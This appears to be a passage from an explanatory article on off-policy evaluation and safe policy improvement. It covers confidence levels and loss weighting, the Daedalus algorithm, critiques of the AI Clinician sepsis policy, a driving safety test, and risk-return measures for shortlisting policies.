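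Uncertainty still matters for deciding whether to collect more data. *Decision curve analysis*, which discusses models that predict patients' outcomes, gives the example of a statistician choosing between two buses. The statistician should take the one that seems faster, and might record more journey times before the next trip. The article also argues that requiring a statistically significant benefit would delay useful models and could make some research infeasible by requiring samples in the millions.

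### How heavily a 95% rule weighs losses

The most obvious defense of a 95% rule is that a loss can matter more than a gain of the same size. A hospital may think it much worse for a dosing policy to harm patients who were doing well than to fail to help others. The question is how much worse losses have to be to justify the rule.

Suppose the posterior distribution of Δ is normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and let $z = \mu/s$. Write $\varphi$ for the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ for its cumulative distribution function. The expected gain counts only the cases where the new policy is better, and the expected loss only those where it is worse:

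$$\text{expected gain} = s\,\big[\varphi(z) + z\,\Phi(z)\big]$$

$$\text{expected loss} = s\,\big[\varphi(z) - z\,(1-\Phi(z))\big]$$

A policy that only just meets a 95% rule has $z$ = 1.645, where $\varphi(z)$ = 0.1031 and $1-\Phi(z)$ = 0.05. The expected loss is then (0.1031 − 0.0822)$s$ = 0.0209$s$, and the expected gain is (0.1031 + 1.5626)$s$ = 1.6657$s$. The gain is about 80 times the loss, so a site that is indifferent about deploying this policy must weigh losses about 80 times as heavily as gains.

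The factor is greater than 19, the odds of 95 to 5, because losses are smaller than gains as well as less likely. The average loss if the new policy is worse is 0.42$s$, compared with an average gain of 1.75$s$ if it is better.

Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, asks a similar question without a prior. The site approves a new policy if its estimated improvement exceeds some multiple of the standard error. For each possible true improvement, the rule has an expected shortfall, which is the size of the mistake times the probability of making it. The rule is optimal by his criterion when the shortfall from adopting worse policies is multiplied by a weight that makes its largest value equal to the largest shortfall from rejecting better ones. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, gives this weight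 as 102 for a 95% rule and 970 for a 99% rule.

With a threshold of 1.645 standard errors, the inferior policy with the largest expected shortfall is 0.41 standard errors below the baseline. The rule adopts it about 2% of the time, so the expected shortfall is 0.0082 standard errors. Among policies better than the baseline, the one with the largest expected shortfall is 1.46 standard errors above it. The rule rejects that policy about 57% of the time, so the expected shortfall is 0.837 standard errors. The ratio of the second shortfall to the first is 102, which matches the first figure. The same calculation gives the other entries in the third column below.

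| Confidence level | Implied weight on losses, normal posterior | Implied weight, worst case | Weight if the size of errors is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 8.5 | 9.7 | 4 |
| 90% | 28 | 34 | 9 |
| 95% | 80 | 102 | 19 |
| 99% | 690 | 970 | 99 |

A site that considers losses three times as bad as gains should use a confidence level of only about 67%, by either method. Tetenov concludes that loss aversion can't easily explain the conventional levels.

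But a site with a 95% rule may be less averse to losses than that, because it may also doubt its estimates. The factor of 80 applies when the posterior probability of improvement is 95%. A confidence bound that just reaches the baseline implies this probability only if the site considered all sizes of improvement equally likely beforehand. If the site instead started with a normal prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error of the estimate, the same result gives a posterior probability of 88%, and the implied weight falls from 80 to about 20.

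In the four-action example with 50 records, the 95% lower bound on A's improvement over the current policy is −0.016, so the site does not deploy A. With equal prior weight on all improvements, deploying A has an expected gain of 0.082 successes per visitor and an expected loss of 0.0023, so the site gives up an expected 8,000 successes over the next 100,000 visitors. For a risk-neutral site that would otherwise deploy A, further evidence could add at most the expected loss, which is only about 230 successes over the same number of visitors.

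A new policy can also be deployed to only some people. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) argues that minimising the average shortfall makes decisions too sensitive to sampling error, and proposes minimising the average squared shortfall instead. The best decision is then to give the new treatment to a fraction of people that rises with the strength of the evidence. For a normal posterior, the fraction is 50% when the posterior mean is zero, 83% when it is half a standard deviation above zero, and 99.6% when it is 1.645 standard deviations above zero. So even this more cautious criterion would give almost everyone a policy that only just passes a 95% test.

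### Other replies to the objection

Switching costs justify caution, but they call for a higher baseline, not a higher confidence level. If retraining staff costs the equivalent of 0.02 successes per visitor, a risk-neutral site should require an expected improvement of more than 0.02, however uncertain the estimate is. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* finds a similar distinction in the work of Hill, a pioneer of medical statistics. He thought fair evidence was enough to replace a probably carcinogenic oil in a workplace, but very strong evidence was needed to make people burn a fuel they disliked at home. High confidence matters more if the site can't reverse the change, because a harmful change that can be reversed causes losses only until the site notices the problem.

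If one harm is the main concern, the site can give that harm its own constraint, as the diabetes experiment did with low blood sugar. The site then doesn't need an extreme confidence level for overall return.

The optimizer's curse is a more serious problem when a site deploys on a point estimate, because a policy with a positive estimated improvement can still perform worse than the baseline. A correct posterior mean already accounts for this selection bias, and a held-out estimate avoids it without a prior. But a risk-neutral site that approves every candidate with a positive held-out estimate can still do badly if most candidates are worse than the baseline.

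This table uses the earlier example with ten rare actions, where the search submits a rare action 70% of the time. Compared with the current policy, A raises expected return by 0.07 and a rare action lowers it by 0.03.

| Confidence level of the held-out test | A passes | A rare action passes | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.7% | 41% | 0.012 |
| 80% | 97% | 11% | 0.018 |
| 90% | 94% | 3% | 0.019 |
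| 95% | 88% | 1.7% | 0.018 |
| 99% | 69% | under 0.1% | 0.014 |

The 95% rule gives a higher average return than approving every positive estimate, although this comparison gives no extra weight to losses. If a site's operators knew how often its search submits bad policies, they could do at least as well by calculating the posterior mean. Otherwise, a strict test can give them some of the same protection. The best level depends on the example. With a test set ten times as large, A would pass at any of these levels, and a strict level would forgo almost no return. Kim (2015), in *How to Choose the Level of Significance*, recommends choosing the level from the sample size, the chance of detecting a real effect and the expected losses from both kinds of error.

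Distrust of priors isn't enough to justify a 95% rule. *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017) explains that a decision maker with no prior should accept any positive estimate if they weigh gains and losses equally and minimise the worst-case shortfall, but should never approve anything new if they instead maximise the worst-case return.

Tetenov's own defence of strict tests is based on the incentives of those who propose something new. In his model, a company knows whether its drug works, pays $c$ for a trial, and earns $b$ if the regulator approves the drug. If a useless drug's chance of approval is below $c/b$, the company expects to lose money by testing it, so it won't submit it. The regulator can therefore deter useless drugs by setting δ at $c/b$, without knowing how common they are. For an average drug, Tetenov estimates $119.2 million in late-stage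 trial costs and $802 million in profits, which gives a δ of 14.9%. For a drug in the top tenth by sales, δ would be 2.7%. A regulator with a trusted prior would always accept weaker evidence than this rule requires.

A team has the same incentives if its organisation rewards it for every policy it gets approved. But submitting another policy for a test on an existing log costs almost nothing, so $c/b$ is close to zero and no practical δ would deter the team. The organisation would do better to limit the number of submissions or make them all share one δ.

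### Deploying repeatedly

Declining to deploy a new policy can also limit what the site learns, because the current policy may produce little data about the alternatives. In the four-action example, 1,000 records from the current policy give a lower bound of 0.474 for always taking B. If the site first deploys a half-and-half mixture of B and the current policy, it takes B 51% of the time, and 1,000 records from the mixture give a lower bound of 0.75 for always taking B.

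*High Confidence Policy Improvement* turns this into an algorithm called Daedalus, after the mythological father who told Icarus to be careful. It starts with a list that contains only the initial policy, and repeats these steps:

1. Run the policy on the list with the highest predicted return, and collect a fixed number of trajectories.
2. Add one fifth of the new trajectories to the training set and the rest to the test set.
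3. Run the batch algorithm on the two sets.
4. If it returns a policy with a higher predicted return than any on the list, add that policy and empty the test set.

Emptying the test set keeps the safety test valid. The old test trajectories helped determine which policy would run next, and therefore which training data the next search would use. If the algorithm kept them, it would test a candidate on data that had influenced its selection.

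Thomas and colleagues nevertheless recommend Daedalus2, the version they used in their experiments, which keeps the old test data and uses them to predict returns. They argue that the old data have little influence on the next candidate and that the benefit of a growing test set is large. The proof no longer applies after the first change of policy, so they rely on the truncated inequality being conservative enough to offset the bias.

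Even with fresh test data, the guarantee applies to each update separately. Over $k$ updates, the probability of approving at least one bad policy can be as high as

$$\min\{1,\,k\delta\}$$

The published paper printed 2δ instead of $k\delta$, an error that Thomas (2017) corrected in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05, the correct limit is 50% for ten updates and 100% for twenty, so there is no guarantee after twenty updates. If the updates were independent, the formula $1-(1-\delta)^k$ would give limits of 40% and 64%. But the updates share training data, and Thomas notes that nobody has proved this formula for them.

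To get one guarantee for a whole year of weekly updates, a site can use δ/52 for each test. This raises the multiplier in the Student's t bound from 1.645 to about 3.10, so each approval needs roughly 3.6 times as much data. If the number of updates isn't known in advance, the site can use $\delta/(k(k+1))$ for update number $k$, since these values never add up to more than δ.

Daedalus2's error rates, below 0.6% on every task, are weaker evidence than they seem. The advertising results come from only ten runs. Even if a quarter of all runs contained an error, ten runs without one would occur about 6% of the time. The baseline also stayed at the initial policy's estimated return throughout, so once the algorithm had found a much better policy, replacing it with a somewhat worse one might not count as an error. A user can prevent this by raising the baseline after each update, but that makes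 it harder for later policies to pass.

Repeated updates can also reduce the information in future logs. Thomas points out that Daedalus may settle on a policy that almost always takes the same action in a given situation. If visitors' behaviour then changes, the logs will contain little evidence about which other action has become better. He suggests keeping the policy partly random, which reduces the return somewhat as long as behaviour stays the same.

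## Advertising, sepsis treatment and shortlists for live testing

In Thomas's advertising test, the prediction and the lower bound both supported choosing the new policy, and its true click rate was higher than both. Thomas found the true rate by running the new policy in the simulator for two million trajectories. The log covered 100,000 visitors, which he considered realistic for this client.

| | Clicks per visit | Gain over current policy | Extra clicks per 100,000 visitors |
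|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.00432 | | |
| New policy, 95% lower bound | 0.00447 | 3% | 150 |
| New policy, predicted | 0.00484 | 12% | 520 |
| New policy, true rate in the simulator | 0.004957 | 15% | 640 |

(Thomas puts the predicted gain at 8%, but his own click rates give 12%.)

A manager who saw only the prediction and one who saw only the bound would both have switched, but the first would have expected 12% more clicks and the second could have promised only 3%. If switching were worthwhile only for a gain of at least 5%, the baseline would be about 0.00454, which is below the prediction but above the bound. The first manager would still have switched, while the second would have kept the worse policy.

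The bound was 0.00049 below the true rate. If this gap shrinks with the square root of the log size, the site would need roughly 60,000 visitors before the bound typically reached the current policy's click rate. A small company with 25,000 visitors a week would need more than two weeks to log that many.

Those figures are for one policy that Thomas had already trained. He also ran the constrained search on logs of 10,000 to 100,000 trajectories. He reports that the bootstrap version found improvements with as few as 1,000, although the smallest log in his chart has 10,000. The starting policy seems to have been much weaker in this experiment than in the first test. The chart's scale runs from about 0.0027, the click rate of random choice, to about 0.0038, so even the best result was below the current policy's click rate of 0.00432 in the first test.

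The company's real visitors never saw these policies. Thomas used the same simulator to generate the log and to calculate the true click rate, so the simulated visitors' behaviour couldn't change between the two. The simulator also gave every visitor ten visits, so a policy that annoyed people couldn't make them stop visiting. The test therefore checks the statistics but not the assumptions behind them. Thomas calls the assumption that visitors' behaviour follows fixed rules "often false", and considers it the main drawback of his bounds.

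### Choosing among 500 sepsis policies

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) applied bound-based selection to hospital records. Sepsis is a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the doses. Every four hours, the AI Clinician recommends one of five dose levels for each treatment, so there are 25 possible actions.

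The code on Imperial College London's *AI Clinician* page builds 500 models and selects the best policy on validation data. The procedure was as follows:

1. Take a random 80% of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital and group the patients' measurements into 750 states.
2. Estimate how often each action leads to each next state, ignoring transitions with fewer than five records, and find the policy with the highest return in this model. Survival earns 100 and death costs 100.
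3. Score that policy on the other 20% of admissions with weighted importance sampling, and use the bootstrap to compute a 95% lower bound.
4. Repeat this 500 times with different groupings, and keep the policy with the highest lower bound.

This applies the highest-bound rule to 500 candidates, each of which had the highest predicted return in its own model. The highest of 500 bounds is likely to be too high, so the team scored the chosen policy again on 79,073 admissions to other American intensive-care units. The median estimate was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the clinicians.

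An estimate of 84.5 is hard to believe. The team discounted rewards by 1% per step, so if every stay lasted 14 steps, the highest possible score would be about 87. The clinicians' 56.9 would imply a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% in the records, but the AI policy's 84.5 would imply a death rate of about 1.4%. If stays were shorter, the same score would allow a higher death rate, but still below 9%. A dosing rule that cut deaths from sepsis by almost half or more would be an extraordinary discovery, so errors in the evaluation are more likely.

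### How few patients count

Importance sampling gives most of the weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends. A common measure of how much data remains is the *effective sample size*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of trajectories when all weights are the same, and it approaches 1 when one trajectory has nearly all the weight. For the five visitors in the first worked example, it is 3.1.

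Long trajectories are again the problem. The average patient had about 14 steps, so if doctors independently chose the recommended action half the time, only one patient in 16,384 would match the policy at every step. The validation set had about 3,400 patients. The team softened the AI policy so that it takes its recommended action 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions. This keeps every patient in the calculation, but a single mismatch typically reduces a patient's weight by a factor of hundreds.

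Real decisions aren't independent from step to step. A stable patient may get no drugs for three days, which matches any policy that recommends no drugs for stable patients. So the patients whose treatment matches a policy at every step tend to be healthier.

This problem persists in newer work. *Smart Imitator*, a 2025 paper on learning from imperfect clinical decisions, reports effective sample sizes for several sepsis policies:

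| Policy | Effective sample size | Predicted return | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 37,915 | 9.40 | 21.36% |
| Neural fitted Q | 80 | 12.80 | 16.04% |
| D3QN | 1,266 | 3.47 | 14.76% |
| Smart Imitator, best version | 860 | 20.40 | 11.87% |

Neural fitted Q and D3QN are existing methods that learn action values with neural networks. The predicted return for neural fitted Q is higher than the clinicians', but the estimate is only about as precise as one from 80 patients. D3QN looks worse than the clinicians by predicted return and much better by estimated mortality, so whether a hospital would want it depends on the measure. *Smart Imitator* describes the effective sample size of 860 as strong alignment with clinicians, but it is only about 2% of the clinicians' figure. The table gives no lower bounds on predicted return, which would at least show how uncertain these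 figures are.

### Missing information about patients

Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients. If the records don't fully describe how sick each patient was, treatment looks harmful, because the treated patients die more often. This is *unmeasured confounding*. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) warns that never treating anyone might look like a good policy in an evaluation that leaves out the severity of illness.

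In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) tried to reproduce the AI Clinician. In most of their runs, a policy that never gives intravenous fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the clinicians.

The AI Clinician's developers responded a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They object that Jeter and colleagues used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They attribute the zero-drug policy's high score to weighted importance sampling, which effectively discards everyone who received a drug and so evaluates this policy only on the healthiest patients. They deny that the AI policy benefits in the same way, arguing that a strong bias would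 make it mostly recommend no drugs, whereas it recommends more vasopressors than the clinicians gave.

The objection about the data is fair, but the last argument is weaker. The AI policy's recommendations came from the fitted models. The importance-weighted scores only determined which of the 500 policies to keep, so the recommendations are little evidence about whether those scores were biased. Their explanation of the zero-drug result also implies that a hospital can't trust a high score without knowing which patients received most of the weight.

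*Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* gives a similar example. Doctors almost never withhold treatment from critically ill patients, so evaluating a policy that always withholds it gives almost no weight to the patients who received treatment and died. Those patients account for most of the negative rewards, so the policy gets a misleadingly high score.

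Komorowski and colleagues also checked their model by simulating 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' policy. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, and the actual rate was 22.5%. This match shows that the model reproduces what happened under the clinicians' decisions, but it doesn't test what would happen under different ones.

*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises a second worry from Jeter and colleagues, that the method may recommend dangerous treatments for severely ill patients. The usual treatments for these patients have consistently low rewards because many of the patients die. Rarer treatments have noisier estimates, so the optimizer's curse may lead the method to choose a dangerous one. Komorowski and colleagues reply that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians had taken the recommended action. But in the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total,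 5% or fewer had.

### Doctors' unknown probabilities

Doctors can't record the probability of each action as an advertising system can, so researchers have to estimate the doctors' policy from the log. Small errors in that estimate multiply over a long stay. If the true probability of the chosen action is 0.30 at every step and the estimate is 0.25, the weight after 14 steps is too large by a factor of about 13. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) studies this kind of miscalibration, with sepsis as one of its cases.

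The AI Clinician team repeated its comparison with 500 different estimates of the clinicians' policy, one for each grouping of the patients. The AI policy's 95% lower bound was above the clinicians' 95% upper bound in 66.4% of the comparisons. The other third were inconclusive, even though the records and the AI policy were the same. An ordinary 95% bound omits this uncertainty because it is calculated as if the behaviour policy were known.

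The estimated policy can also misdescribe the doctors even when all its frequencies are right. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) points out that the estimated policy treats a doctor's choice within each state as random. A doctor who sees something that isn't in the records isn't choosing at random, and may get better results than the AI policy despite having the lower estimated return.

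### Why more data doesn't help

The tolerance δ covers only the error that comes from which patients happened to end up in the log. A false assumption shifts the whole estimate and the bound with it.

Suppose half of all patients are severely ill and the records don't show which ones. Doctors treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. Treatment raises the survival rate of severely ill patients from 30% to 60%. Mildly ill patients survive 95% of the time with or without treatment.

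| Policy | Estimated survival | True survival |
|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 0.885 | 0.625 |
| Always treat | 0.635 | 0.775 |
| Current practice | 0.760 | 0.760 |

Doctors treat half of the patients overall, so an untreated patient gets a weight of 2 under the policy that never treats. But 90% of the untreated patients are mild cases, so the estimate is far too high. The 95% Student's t bound for never treating is typically 0.833 with 1,000 patients and 0.880 with 100,000, both above the baseline of 0.760.

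Collecting more data makes the safety test worse here. With 100 patients, a policy of never treating would pass in only about 35% of logs, because the bound is still wide. With 1,000 patients, it would pass in about 99%, even though it would lower survival by more than 13 percentage points. A held-out test set doesn't help, because sicker patients were more likely to be treated there too. Data from a second group of hospitals doesn't help either if doctors there also give more treatment to sicker patients.

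If the records included severity, an untreated severe case would get a weight of 10 and an untreated mild case about 1.1. The estimate would then be correct on average, at 0.625. Removing the bias requires better information about why doctors chose each treatment, which a stricter confidence level does not provide.

Agreement between several estimators isn't reassuring either if they all use the same records. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) presents AI Clinician II, a successor that scored above both the clinicians and the original system under three estimators. All three used records of the same doctors' decisions, so unmeasured differences between patients could have affected all of them. The weights were also so extreme that the paper limited them to between 10⁻³⁰ and 10¹⁰.

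*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment with simulated sepsis patients, where researchers could measure such errors by calculating what would have happened under the new policy. Weighted importance sampling and a model-based estimate were both too optimistic. The researchers then looked at individual patients who had died but who, according to the learned model, would have gone home under the new policy. Doctors could check real patients' records in the same way to judge whether the predicted recovery is plausible.

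Komorowski and colleagues describe the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that is "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device, and say it needs prospective testing before clinical use. That is reasonable, but it means they used the lower bound to select a policy for further study, and the bound was not enough evidence for treating patients with that policy.

### A safety test for driving policies

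Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, run a safety test before each update to a simulated car's driving policy. The car drives 39 trajectories under its current policy. The method trains a candidate policy on a third of them and uses the rest to compute a 90% bootstrap lower bound on the candidate's return. The candidate replaces the current policy only if this bound is above the current policy's estimated return. A rule-based driver takes over whenever the learned policy seems worse than the rules.

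When a truck 15 metres ahead suddenly cut in front of the car, the method's final return was 44.7% higher than that of PPO, a standard learning algorithm without such a test. When a vehicle 10 metres ahead braked hard, the method's final return was 108.2% higher than PPO's. The method trains its candidates with the same kind of objective as PPO, so the improvement probably comes from the test.

Hu and colleagues say that the test ensures steady improvement, but as with Daedalus, the guarantee applies to each update separately. At 90% confidence per test, no overall guarantee remains after ten tests. Rare accidents are a more serious problem. The first test uses only 26 trajectories, and if one trajectory in 100 ends in a collision, there is a 77% chance that none of the 26 does. The bootstrap bound could then look excellent for a car that crashes far too often. Crashes in a simulator do no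 harm, but limiting collisions on a road would require a separate constraint and much more data.

### Using the log to choose what to test

An organisation that can run small live experiments can use the log to shortlist $k$ policies, run each on some of its visitors, and keep the best. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, regard this as a more practical use of off-policy estimates than choosing the final policy directly from them, and ask how to judge an estimator that produces the shortlist.

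Researchers usually judge estimators by mean squared error (the average squared difference between estimated and true returns), rank correlation (how well the estimated order of policies matches the true order) and regret (how far the chosen policy falls short of the best one). Kiyohara and colleagues construct two estimators, X and Y, that score the same on all three, with a mean squared error of 11.3, a rank correlation of 0.413 and a regret of zero. X underestimates some nearly optimal policies, while Y overestimates some bad ones. Both shortlists of three contain the best policy, but Y's also contains bad policies that real visitors would experience during the test.

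To tell them apart, Kiyohara and colleagues adapt the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare an asset's return with its volatility. For a shortlist of $k$ policies and a current policy $\pi_0$,

$$\text{SharpeRatio@}k = \frac{\text{best@}k - V(\pi_0)}{\text{std@}k}$$

Here best@$k$ is the highest true return on the shortlist, and std@$k$ is the standard deviation of the $k$ true returns. Computing the ratio requires true returns, so researchers can use it to compare estimators in a simulator, but an organisation can't calculate it from a log. X has a higher ratio than Y because their numerators are equal and Y's shortlist has a larger standard deviation.

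They then compared five estimators on seven simulated control tasks, including mountain car, pole balancing and a hopping robot. They repeated the experiment ten times per task, each time with ten candidate policies and a log of 10,000 trajectories. This table shows how often SharpeRatio@5 and each of the usual measures ranked different estimators first.

| Usual measure | Disagreements in 70 trials |
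|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 36 |
| Mean squared error | 42 |
| Regret | 59 |

If two measures each picked one of five estimators at random, they would disagree in about 56 of 70 trials. SharpeRatio@5 and regret agreed no more often than chance. However, regret here concerns only the single top-ranked policy, and several estimators may have had the same regret.

On the mountain car task, marginal importance sampling, which weights individual situations and actions instead of whole trajectories, scored best on mean squared error and regret. But when it-selected shortlists had more than three policies, they included some of the worst ones. A form of ordinary importance sampling scored best on SharpeRatio@4, and a fitted value function scored best on SharpeRatio@7. No estimator was best on every task, and the doubly robust methods didn't consistently beat the simpler ones. An organisation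 therefore can't assume that an estimator with low average error will give it a good shortlist.

### Spread as a measure of risk

The disagreements show that SharpeRatio@k measures something different, but they don't show that it measures risk well. A policy far above the others raises the standard deviation just as one far below them does.

The four-action example shows the problem. With 1,000 records and $k$ = 2, A and C have the highest lower bounds, while B and C have the highest predicted returns. The current policy's true return is 0.52.

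| Shortlist | True returns | Best minus current | Spread | SharpeRatio@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.60, 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 4.7 |
| B and C | 0.80, 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 4.0 |

The ratio is higher for A and C than for B and C, although B is better than A. No policy on either list is worse than the current one, so the larger spread in the second row puts no one at risk. Kiyohara and colleagues also count the current policy as a candidate. Adding it to both lists would make both ratios about 2.4, even though the improvement is twice as large with B.

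Another of their examples points to a related problem. They compare a cautious estimator, which consistently underestimates, with one that ranks policies at random. The ratio favours the cautious estimator when the current policy is poor. When the current policy is very good, it favours random selection, because the cautious shortlist offers little improvement and the random one may contain a better policy. But this is also when a random shortlist is most likely to contain policies worse than the current one. The spread doesn't change when the current policy improves, so the ratio doesn't account for this added harm.

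A more direct approach is to add up the returns. Suppose the site splits 1,000 visitors equally between the two policies on its shortlist, then gives the next 9,000 visitors the better one. If the test identifies the better policy, the shortlist of A and C produces 630 successes during the test and 5,940 afterwards, for a total of 6,570. The shortlist of B and C produces 7,930. Keeping the current policy would produce 5,200. The total depends on the average return during the test and the better policy's return afterwards, not on the spread.

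A wide bound is therefore less of a reason to reject a policy when it can be tested live. B's lower bound of 0.474 is below the baseline, so B would fail a safety test for full deployment. But if its true return were exactly 0.474, a live test on 500 visitors would produce only about 23 fewer successes than the baseline and would probably reveal the problem. If its return is 0.80 as predicted, the site gains 0.14 successes per visitor over C for as long as it uses B.

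This reasoning depends on the harm being small and reversible. Better survival after a trial can't make up for deaths during it, so a hospital has reason to look at the worst policy on the shortlist as well as the total. Kiyohara and colleagues also report how well the $k$-th policy on each shortlist performs, which shows how adding one more policy to the test would affect the people who receive it.
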